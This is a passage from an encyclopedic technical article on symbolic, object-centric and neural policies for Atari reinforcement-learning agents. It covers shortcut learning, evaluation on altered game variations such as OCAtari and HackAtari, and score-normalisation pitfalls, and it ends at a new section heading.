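# Symbolic and neurosymbolic policies for Atari, and whether avoiding shortcuts requires them

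## What a shortcut is and what makes a policy symbolic

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Since 2013, researchers have trained many such agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, usually with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. The resulting policy is a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the strategy is by reading them. A symbolic policy consists of readable rules, decision trees, formulas or programs that refer to named objects and their properties, such as the height of a ball or the distance to an enemy. A neurosymbolic policy combines neural networks with such rules.

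Neural agents for Atari often score well by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but fails when the game changes without changing the task. In Pong, for example, an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This weakness accounts for much of the interest in symbolic policies. Some researchers hold that policies should work on named objects, so that people can see and remove such shortcuts. Experiments from 2025 suggest that hiding the background of the image, without naming any object, removes much of the same shortcut.

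### The games and the pixel agents

Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software layer around an Atari emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented it as a test of general competence, in which one agent design should handle dozens of games it was not tuned for. At each step the agent receives a 160-by-210-pixel screen in 128 colours and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game's score since the last frame.

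The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, which the environment also exposes. Anyone who knows which byte holds the ball's position can read it without looking at the screen, or overwrite it to change the game. Raw access to the memory does not help a learner much, though. An agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained on the individual memory bits did no better than their image-based agents.

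In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the input format that much later work kept. They converted each frame to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, then stacked the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is flying. A pixel agent is an agent whose network receives this stack and no separate information about objects. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small learned filters across the image to detect the same local pattern wherever it appears.

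Their algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, estimates the total future reward that would follow each action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it stores its experiences, samples them at random, and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The method beat all earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three. A 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, extended it to 49 games. Only the training method was general, because a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

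Many of the later object-based agents use proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For each action taken, PPO estimates an advantage $\hat A$, the amount by which the action turned out better or worse than the policy's average in that situation, and makes good actions more probable and bad ones less. One oversized step on noisy data can wreck a working policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore takes the ratio $r$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

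$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a common setting for Atari, raising a good action's probability by more than a tenth in one update does not increase PPO's objective any further. DQN and PPO both learn from reward alone, and neither has a term for why an action was right.

### Several policies, one training score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses a toy problem to show a consequence of this. The researchers trained a fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The training pictures contained no evidence that shape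 was the intended rule. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

On their definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data of the same kind, yet fails on systematically different data where the intended rule still works. The same idea carries over to games. Write $J_0(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ in the training game and $J_v(\pi)$ for its average score in a variation $v$, an altered version that the agent plays without further training. Two policies can satisfy

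$$J_0(\pi_1) = J_0(\pi_2) \quad\text{while}\quad J_v(\pi_1) \gg J_v(\pi_2).$$

As long as the training game stays the same, training reward cannot distinguish $\pi_1$ from $\pi_2$, no matter how long training lasts. Philosophers of science would call this underdetermination.

Which solution a system learns depends on its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the quantity that training optimises and the optimisation method. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from taking the position shortcut. This is directly relevant to the Atari dispute because convolution does not involve named objects.

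The Arcade Learning Environment supplied an even plainer case. It was originally deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same game, and an agent could do well by memorising a sequence while ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute that does roughly this. It averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. The paper then introduced sticky actions, which give the environment a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. This randomness made memorising ineffective without changing what the agents saw or how they represented it.

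An agent can fail on an altered game without relying on a shortcut. If the cars in a road-crossing game drive twice as fast, a lower score may only mean that the game got harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrate on simplifications, which are variations on which people's scores hold steady or rise. A sharp drop on a simplification is good evidence that the policy depended on something the task did not require. To identify the cue, an experimenter has to change one suspected cue at a time or read the policy.

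### Extraction, encoding and policy

Researchers use "symbolic" for at least three separate design choices. The first is extraction, meaning what the system recovers from the screen. It may recover nothing, only the objects' bounding boxes, or each object's type, position, size and colour. Either a learned detector or a program that reads the game's memory can do this. The second is encoding, the form in which the policy receives the result. The third is the class of policy that turns this input into an action.

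| Agent | Extraction | Encoding | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | none | stack of grey images | neural network |
| Agent with object masks | bounding boxes | images with everything outside the boxes blacked out | neural network |
| Network on an object list | type, position and size of each object | vector of numbers | neural network |
| Tree, rule or program agent | object properties, often with relations such as distance | vector of numbers or logical facts | readable tree, rules or program |

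Only the bottom row describes a symbolic policy. A neural network that takes an object list as input causes the most confusion. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues test one that they call "Semantic Vector". It receives the positions, bounding boxes and class labels of the objects in two consecutive frames and passes them through an ordinary multilayer neural network. The input is symbolic because every number in it has a name, but the policy is about as hard to read as a pixel agent's. Yet they refer to "symbolic/object-centric agents" as if they were one group. When such a network fails on an altered game, the result is evidence against relying on object lists to prevent shortcuts, but it doesn't show how a tree or a set of rules over the same list would have performed.

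Extracting objects and encoding them symbolically are also separate steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) distinguish finding where objects are from symbolic extraction, which assigns them roles and relationships, and they question whether avoiding the Pong shortcut requires the latter. They also note that symbolic extraction often requires an expert to fix the maximum number of objects, their categories and the properties to record before training starts. These choices make it harder to tell whether the symbolic encoding is responsible when an agent avoids a shortcut. Suppose someone who knows about the Pong shortcut leaves the opponent out of the object list, and the agent then learns to follow the ball. That person removed the shortcut. The list made this convenient, but painting over the opponent's paddle in the image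 would have withheld the same information.

A readable policy is not necessarily a good one. "If the ball is above my paddle, move up" and "if the opponent's paddle is above mine, move up" are equally symbolic, but the second rule is a shortcut. Because the rule is readable, a person can notice the word "opponent" and delete it. That is a real advantage for inspecting and repairing a policy after training, but it is a separate question whether the learner would have picked the rule about the ball by itself, and an argument for one is not an argument for the other.

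### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The question whether avoiding shortcuts requires symbols therefore needs splitting, and each part can refer to symbolic input or to symbolic policies.

If symbols are *necessary*, every agent without them will take the shortcut. One agent without symbols refutes this if it plays the original game well and keeps its score when the cue disappears. An agent with object masks that plays Pong properly shows that symbols aren't necessary in Pong, but it is weak evidence about a game where the misleading cue is itself an object's appearance, which a mask may preserve. A defender of symbols could reply that a bounding box is already a kind of symbol. This is somewhat persuasive for extraction, since someone or something must decide what counts as an object, but hardly at all for encoding or policy, because the network still receives an image.

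If symbols are *sufficient*, an agent that has them will not take shortcuts. One clear failure by a symbolic agent on a simplified game is again enough to refute this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report such failures and conclude that object-centred input helps but is not sufficient.

The claim that symbols are merely helpful is the weakest of the three and takes the most work to establish. It requires pairs of agents that differ in only one respect, tested over many games and several training runs, and such pairs are rare. In the comparison by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, some of the mask-based agents had trained for 40 million frames while other agents had trained for 200 million, so a difference between them could come from the input or from the amount of training. The kind of change made to the game also matters. An agent whose object list has no entry for colour will pass any test that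 only recolours the objects, as long as the extractor still finds them, so passing is almost no evidence about the strategy it learned. Changes to how objects behave are more informative for such an agent.

### Measuring a drop

Atari games score on wildly different scales, so researchers convert raw scores before averaging them. Let $A$ be the agent's score, $R$ the score of an agent that acts at random and $H$ that of a human expert, with the subscripts $o$ for the original game and $v$ for the variation. The three usual measures are:

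$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

$$\text{game-normalised score} = \frac{A_v}{A_o}$$

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(A_v - R_v) - (A_o - R_o)}{|A_o - R_o|}$$

In an invented game, random play earns 100 points and an expert earns 1,100. An agent scores 900 on the original and 300 on an easier variation, where random play earns 200. Its human-normalised score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 if the original reference scores are used for both versions. Random play would earn most of the 300 points, so the game-normalised score of 0.33 overstates how much skill the agent kept. The performance change subtracts each version's random-play score before comparing them, which gives (100 − 800)/800, or −87.5%.

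Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues use the original game's human score for altered games, and concede that the correct method would be to test people on each variation. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier warned about the human reference, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge to a game that an agent lacks. A human-normalised score of 1 means that an agent earned as many points as the human reference, but does not show that it played in the same way.

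Ratios are misleading when the starting score is low or negative. In Skiing, the pixel-based PPO agent of Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues scores about −3,204. If a variation lowered its score to −6,408, its game-normalised score would be 2.0, as if its performance had doubled. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a normalised score of 0 means an even match, not a collapse.

Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes, shows how relative losses can mislead when scores are low. The same PPO method scores only about 47 points on the original and 10 when the floes stand still. That is a 79% loss, but the agent had hardly learned the game, since DQN scored about 2,409 on the original in the same experiments. DQN's score fell to 41 with the floes still, and that collapse is worth explaining. Performance change corrects for sign and for random play, but it also becomes erratic when the original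 score is close to random. An agent that scores 2 points above random on the original and 6 above it on the variation shows an improvement of 200%. Any relative figure therefore has to be reported with the raw scores.

Both Blüml papers summarise many runs with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 400, the ordinary mean is about 59 and the interquartile mean is 12.5. The papers also report a bootstrap interval, which is found by resampling the results many times and recording how much the interquartile mean moves. Trimming limits the effect of one lucky run, but it can also understate failures caused by shortcuts. Suppose three training runs yield ten test episodes each, and one run learned a shortcut that ruins all ten of its episodes on the variation. After trimming, the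 failed run has a sixth of the weight in the average, although a third of the trained agents failed.

The two papers also use different test conditions. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues leave sticky actions on during testing. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues train with sticky actions but switch them off for their main tests, to isolate the effect of the altered game. Scores for the same game and the same kind of agent are therefore not directly comparable between the papers.

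## Early object-based agents and the first tests on altered games (2008 to 2022)

Researchers first became interested in objects mostly to build agents that needed less experience and could reuse more of it, rather than to avoid shortcuts. An agent that treats every screen as a separate state has to learn at each wall that walls block its way, whereas a person learns it once. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used the Atari game Frostbite as the test case for this gap between agents and people. DQN had reached human level on 29 of 49 games but had particular trouble with Frostbite, where each jump onto a new row of ice floes adds to an igloo. Lake and colleagues suspected that DQN might be learning the games very differently from people.

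### Rules stated over objects

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. In its plain form, a state is a label with no internal structure. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) introduced a version with structured states, the object-oriented Markov decision process, in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Every object belongs to a class, such as taxi or wall, and has attributes, such as $x$ and $y$. The state is the list of all attribute values. A relation is a yes-or-no function of two objects.

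Their main example is a taxi that carries a passenger across a grid with walls. One rule of that world reads

$$\text{North} \,\wedge\, \neg\,\mathrm{touch}_N(\text{taxi}, \text{wall}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{taxi}.y \leftarrow \text{taxi}.y + 1 .$$

If there is a wall directly north of the taxi, the action North does nothing. This rule contains no coordinates, so an agent that learns it at one wall can apply it at every other wall.

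The learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds such rules by comparing cases. It writes each situation as a string of seven ones and zeros, one for each relation or attribute that might matter. Suppose the taxi drives east twice, from situations 1001001 and 1000001. These differ only in the fourth digit, which records whether there is a wall to the west. DOORMAX replaces that digit with a wildcard, meaning that a wall behind the taxi doesn't affect driving east. The algorithm also tests different descriptions of the effect. After the first trip, "add 1 to $x$" and "set $x$ to 3" both fit. The second trip ends at $x = 4$, which rules out "set $x$ to 3".

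On a 5-by-5 grid with 500 states, DOORMAX needed 529 steps to learn optimal behaviour from six test positions. On a 10-by-10 grid with 7,200 states, it needed 821. A comparison algorithm, which was given which variables influence one another but no relations between objects, needed 1,676 steps on the smaller grid and 19,866 on the larger. Much of this saving depends on the "touch" relations, which the researchers supplied. For the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall, they had to add diagonal versions so that the agent could handle ladders. A simple program identified the objects on that screen by clusters of colour. DOORMAX learned the screen in 494 actions and then crossed it in 94, the minimum.

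The rules describe how the world behaves, and the agent plans its actions from them, so the world model is symbolic but the policy is not written as rules. The algorithm also required a world without randomness. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) later showed that the framework could learn only some classes of task efficiently, and proposed a version that covers more.

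### Learning the symbols as well

Diuk and colleagues wrote their object classes by hand. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, considered handwritten symbols the main weakness of classical symbolic AI, because such symbols get their meaning from the designer and cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment. They proposed that a neural network should learn the symbols and a symbolic component should choose the actions. They expected symbols to let an agent notice that Pong and Breakout both have a paddle and a ball, freely recombine what it knows, and use common-sense assumptions and causal rules.

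Their prototype played a toy game, not an Atari game. A plus sign moves around a board, gains a point for each cross it touches and loses one for each circle. A small network, trained on 5,000 random boards to compress and reconstruct the image, picks out salient spots and sorts them into types by how strongly they activate its filters. A tracker then matches objects between frames by distance, type and number of neighbours. For every pair of object types $i$ and $j$, the agent keeps a table $Q^{ij}$ of the expected reward for each action, given the change in relative position between two nearby objects. It adds up the tables that apply and takes the best action:

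$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i,j} Q^{ij}(s^{ij}, a).$$

The researchers measured what share of the collected objects were crosses, so that indiscriminate collecting gives about 50%.

| Training boards | Test boards | Symbolic agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed grid | fixed grid | about 70% | 100% |
| random | random | about 70% | about 50% |
| fixed grid | random | about 70% | about 50% |

On the fixed grid, DQN learned to move down a diagonal that happened to hold only crosses. This is a clear shortcut, and it beat the symbolic agent as long as the board stayed the same. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because DQN also stayed near chance when it trained on random boards. It never learned the general game within the 1,000 training epochs. The symbolic agent received only relative positions within a short radius, so it could not store a route by its place on the board. A neural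 network given a small image centred on the plus sign would be under much the same restriction, so the experiment cannot show that the symbols caused the result.

### Schema Networks and the Breakout variations

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, returned to learning the rules of the world and tested the result on altered layouts of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Their system receives a list of entities, here single pixels labelled as parts of a brick, paddle, wall or ball. A schema is a small cause-and-effect rule, for example that a part of the paddle will be one place further left if the action is "left". It fires when all its preconditions hold, and an attribute $\alpha$ is true at the next step if any of its schemas fires:

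$$\phi_k = \alpha_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \alpha_H \wedge \text{action}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{next}} = \phi_1 \vee \dots \vee \phi_Q \vee \Lambda .$$

The term $\Lambda$ keeps an object where it is when no schema predicts a move. The learner adds schemas one at a time and accepts only those that make no false predictions on the data so far. To act, the system looks for the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

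The main baseline was A3C, a neural method in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and pool their experience. One version received only the image, and the other also received 34 image channels marking the shapes and the parts of the paddle. The agents did not train on the variations in the table, but before the last one, all of them trained with randomly placed penalty bricks.

| Variation | A3C, image | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
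|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Brick group that reappears elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Penalty bricks all on one side | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle or adding a wall barely lowered its score. Kansky and colleagues give no standard Breakout score for A3C, so we can't tell how far its score fell. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, very few for a method of this kind, and the first four rows average its two best runs out of five. It may have played standard Breakout badly too.

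The middle column matters most for the later dispute because it shows that object information alone was not enough for a neural policy to adapt to new layouts. Entity information helped A3C with the raised paddle and the three balls, though results varied widely around both averages, and it made almost no difference with the wall or the moving target. The Schema Network had the entities too, but it also had a learned model and made a new plan in each layout, which helps because a wall in the middle requires aiming that a fixed habit from standard Breakout doesn't provide. The experiment is good evidence for planning with a correct model, but it provides little evidence about symbolic policies that map objects directly to actions. The approach also relied on a deterministic game and a vision system that supplied the entities without error.

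### Pixel agents on other modes of the same game

Atari cartridges included variations of their games, which players chose with the console's switches. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested DQN on nine of these variations from four games. Atari's designers had made them to entertain people rather than to make an agent look bad. DQN trained for 50 million frames on the default mode and then played the others without further training.

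The researchers also tried two standard ways to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training data. One adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large network weights $\theta$. The other, dropout, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on a few of them. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on the new mode for 50 million more frames.

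| Variation | Default mode | Moved | Moved, regularised | Trained only on the variation | Regularised and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| HERO, start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| HERO, start at level 10 | 9,034 | 34 | 30 | 326 | 211 |
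| Breakout, invisible bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 699 | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

Regularisation recovered part of the loss in Freeway and Space Invaders but none of it in HERO at level 10, and it made performance in Breakout worse. It also lowered scores on the default mode, in Breakout from 72.5 to 34.1. Even the improvement in heavy Freeway traffic was modest, as the regularised agent scored 5.8 there and an agent that only repeats the single best action scores 5.0.

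Fine-tuning helped much more. The fine-tuned agents had trained for 100 million frames in total, so the fair comparison is with an agent trained only on the variation for the same number of frames. In heavy Freeway traffic, the fine-tuned agent scored 25.4 and the agent trained only on the variation scored 7.5. In HERO at level 5, the agent trained only on the variation scored higher, with 5,027 against 4,105. The networks had evidently learned visual features worth keeping even where their policies failed. But an agent that needs 50 million more frames has relearned the game, so fine-tuning is no evidence that its original policy used the right cues.

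### Why a drop on a harder game proves little

Much of the loss in these tests may come from difficulty. The column for agents trained only on the variation allows a rough separation. Write $\pi$ for the agent moved from the default mode and $\pi_v$ for one trained on variation $v$. Then

$$J_0(\pi) - J_v(\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J_0(\pi) - J_v(\pi_v)\big]}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\big[J_v(\pi_v) - J_v(\pi)\big]}_{\text{failure to transfer}} .$$

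For HERO at level 10, the total loss is about 9,000 points, and difficulty accounts for 97% of it because DQN barely learns that mode even when trained only on it. When the cars in Freeway change speed, the loss is 15.6 points, and 90% of it is failure to transfer. Failure to transfer is even clearer in Space Invaders with moving shields, where agents trained on that mode scored slightly higher than agents on the default mode, so difficulty cannot explain the fall from 699 to 259.

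This separation is only as reliable as its reference agent. In the hardest Freeway mode, DQN scored 0.0 when trained from scratch but 25.4 after regularised fine-tuning, so training from scratch greatly understates the achievable score. A failure to transfer also doesn't prove that an agent learned a shortcut. An agent that times its crossings by the steady speed of the cars has learned something true about the default game. It is debatable whether changing the speed leaves the task intact, and nobody had tested whether people also lose points on the same modes.

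The learning curves are stronger evidence of over-specialisation. Farebrother and colleagues tested the Freeway agent on the other modes every 500,000 frames. In the modes with heavier traffic, its score rose and then fell, while its score on the default mode kept improving. The difficulty of those modes was constant, so it cannot have caused the later decline. But the curves do not show which cue the agent relied on.

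### Object masks without a symbolic policy

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up the Frostbite challenge with a much smaller change than Schema Networks. They used Rainbow, a neural learner that combines several improvements to DQN, and altered only its input. For each of the last four frames they computed eight masks from the colours and positions of the pixels. Each mask is a black-and-white picture that marks where one type of object is, such as the player, the ice floes or the bear. (The object masks of 2025 come in four kinds, some of which keep the objects' appearance.)

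Each agent trained for ten million steps, about 185 hours of play, with ten agents in each of four conditions. In the "grouped" condition, the agents received the ordinary image plus a single mask that marked all moving objects without telling them apart.

| Input | Score after 1 day of play | Score after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 2,443 | 9,748 |
| Image and eight masks | 2,352 | 14,277 |
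| Eight masks only | 2,428 | 14,698 |
| Image and one grouped mask | 4,426 | 13,169 |

The masks raised the final score by nearly half. A larger network without masks did no better than the ordinary image-based agent, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. The eight masks gave no advantage on the first day, which counts against the hope that objects alone would make agents learn as fast as people.

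The grouped mask showed the agent only where something was moving, but it closed about three-quarters of the gap in score between the image alone and the image with eight masks. The remaining difference, about 1,100 points, is smaller than the standard error of either average. In this game, the agent seems to have benefited more from knowing the objects' locations than their types.

Further tests showed that agents given masks relied heavily on them. When the researchers blanked out the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo, scores collapsed, even for agents whose image input still showed the object. The image-based agents, meanwhile, failed to recognise a finished igloo as valuable once the background turned dark, although the igloo itself looked the same.

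The researchers also surrounded the player with fish, which are worth points, or with crabs, which are deadly, and recorded how much future reward the networks predicted. Agents with eight masks rated the fish as good and the crabs as bad, while image-based agents rated both as bad. The agents with masks rated an alien sprite from Space Invaders like a fish or a crab, depending on which mask the researchers put it in. By choosing the mask, the researchers had already told the agent whether the alien was food, which makes this result less impressive. Davidson and Lake also measured these predictions on edited screens and did not measure scores on an altered game.

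Still, the design separated object information from readable policies, which earlier systems had combined. Object information improved Rainbow even though its input remained a stack of images and its policy remained a neural network that nobody could read. Anyone who later claimed that a readable policy generalises better would therefore have to show that the advantage did not come from the object information alone.

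### What was missing in 2022

Researchers had no common way to extract objects from Atari games. Diuk and colleagues had used colour clusters on one screen, Davidson and Lake had written colour and position rules for one game, and Kansky and colleagues had assumed a working vision system. A tool called AtariARI listed the memory locations of some information in some games, but raw memory values are often not positions. Detectors that learned to find objects without labels were unreliable. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, compared two of them on seven games by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. SPACE averaged 31%, and SPOC, from 2022, averaged 77%. In Pong, SPACE scored 11%. An agent that fails to detect the ball that often will play badly whatever its policy, so comparing object-based agents from different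 groups also meant comparing their detectors.

The choice of altered games was just as limited. The built-in modes that Farebrother and colleagues used mostly added speed, traffic or hidden objects. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, who evaluated agents on simplified games in 2025, wrote that nobody had done so systematically before. None of the early studies gave a readable policy and a neural network the same object information and then tested both on an easier version of the game.

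## Reading objects from game memory and writing policies as rules (2023 to 2024)

An Atari game needs the position of every moving object to draw a frame, so the console's 128 bytes of memory must contain these positions. OCAtari, a 2023 tool by Delfosse and colleagues, reads them from memory and returns a list of named objects at every step. Researchers could then work on the policy without first solving the vision problem. Knowing what the memory holds also let them change the games.

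### From memory cells to an object list

The memory comes without labels, so Delfosse and colleagues had to map it game by game. They first wrote a slower extractor that works on the screen image. Atari programmers drew most objects in a few fixed colours, and this extractor looks for each object's colour in the region where it can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as some score digits, but the paddle never leaves a known rectangle.

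People, random agents and DQN agents then played the games while the screen extractor recorded the objects. The researchers correlated the objects' properties with each of the 128 bytes. A byte that rises and falls with the ball's height probably stores that height. One can check this by changing the byte and seeing whether the ball moves.

The last step was to write a decoding program for each game, because a stored value is often not a screen coordinate. River Raid, for example, stores some positions as a grid point plus an offset, and other games pack an object's orientation, offset and type into one byte. As a hypothetical example, a byte might hold 37, which is 2 × 16 + 5. If 2 is the grid column, 5 is the offset and each column is 20 pixels wide, the object is at x = 2 × 20 + 5 = 45. An agent given 37 would have to discover this arithmetic itself.

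During play, OCAtari runs the decoding program on the current memory to produce a list of objects. Each object has a category, a position, a size and a colour, and some have an orientation or a value, such as the level of an oxygen bar. A learner usually receives only part of this information. Delfosse and colleagues gave PPO the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames, so that it could infer their motion. In Pong, this input is 12 numbers, the x and y coordinates of two paddles and a ball in each of the two frames. Small networks with this kind of input did at least as well as PPO agents using pixels on eight original games.

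### Checking the list

To test the memory reader, Delfosse and colleagues compared it with their screen extractor over 500 frames per game and agent. An object counted as correct if the two methods placed its centre within five pixels of each other. The average F1 score over all supported games was about 90%. On the seven games that also had SPACE and SPOC results, it was 94%, far above either detector's average, although SPOC did slightly better on Ms. Pac-Man.

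The reference was another program by the same people rather than human labels, so the score doesn't drop if both programs miss the same kind of object. Some disagreements are also harmless, because the memory still contains objects that blink, overlap or have briefly vanished from the screen. With a random agent playing Pong, the screen extractor found only 60% of the balls that the memory reader listed, but the memory reader missed no visible balls. An agent using the list may therefore have information that a pixel agent lacks, which makes comparing them slightly unfair.

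Averages also hide errors that matter to a player, such as missiles left off the list of objects, which a policy then cannot dodge. When a random agent played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, the memory reader found only 44% of the enemy missiles that the screen extractor found. When DQN played, it found 85%.

### Learned extractors

SPACE and Slot Attention, both from 2020, learn to find objects in unlabeled images. SPACE divides the image into a grid. For each cell, a network predicts whether there is an object and its position, size and appearance, while a separate part of the model handles the background. The model learns by reconstructing the original image from these pieces.

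Slot Attention uses a fixed number of vectors, called slots, that compete for parts of the image. If $k_i$ describes image location $i$ and $q_j$ describes slot $j$, the share of that location that goes to the slot is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(k_i \cdot q_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The shares for each location add up to one, so a slot can only gain part of the image at the expense of the others. The slots then update themselves from the locations they won, and the competition repeats. Here too, training usually relies on reconstructing the image.

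Reconstruction is an awkward objective for Atari because missing a ball of a few pixels adds almost nothing to the error, even though a player that loses track of the ball loses the game. The extracted pieces are also unlabeled, so someone has to identify which slot is the ball before a rule can refer to it. However, these methods need only images, so they can in principle handle a game whose memory nobody has decoded.

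OCAtari's object names come from prior knowledge, because its developers fixed the types, number and properties of the objects in each game in advance. They defined objects as small elements the player can interact with, which excludes walls and mazes. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not stored in the console's memory, so OCAtari's list of objects for that game includes the ghosts but not the corridors.

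### Writing to the same memory

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used the map to change games by writing to memory, rather than to read objects from it. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

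Editing a memory cell works only if the game program later uses the edited value. Pong keeps the opponent's position in both cell 21 and cell 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

This made it possible to build Lazy Enemy, a variation of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. At each step, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions to tell which way it is moving. If the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's paddle to where the paddle was when it hit the ball. The agent's task is the same, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going.

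HackAtari can apply an edit at every step, as here, or once at the start of a game, for example to load another maze. It can also replace the reward without changing the memory. It offers 50 variations. But it cannot rewrite the game program, so an edit can only change what the program looks up in memory. A separate filter can recolour any pixel after the console has drawn the frame, but it is slow, so the researchers recommend it only for testing.

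Delfosse and colleagues tested pixel-based PPO agents, each trained for 10 million frames, and at least three people per game. The people practised only on the original version.

| Variation | PPO, original | PPO, moved to variation | PPO, trained on variation | People, original | People, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
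| Freeway, aligned cars | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The Pong result is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Agents trained on the variation did slightly better than agents trained on the original, so difficulty cannot explain a fall of nearly 29 points. The edit changed only the opponent's movement, so that movement must be the cue the agents relied on. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel agent had seen only one maze during training and probably remembered routes through it. This is over-specialisation, but it is hard to call the maze's walls a misleading cue.

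Even the agents trained on the Kangaroo and Donkey Kong variations scored 0, although people found these versions much easier. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO had never seen a reward for reaching the end of a level. Without enemies or barrels, nothing nearby earned points, and the agents never found the distant goal. These two collapses therefore come from a failure of exploration and are not evidence of which cues the original policy used. People also scored lower on one-armed Boxing, so it is not a simplification.

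All the agents in this table learned from pixels, so it doesn't show whether a readable policy would have done better. Its human averages are also uncertain because so few people played. A much larger HackAtari evaluation addressed this weakness in 2025.

### Weighted logical rules

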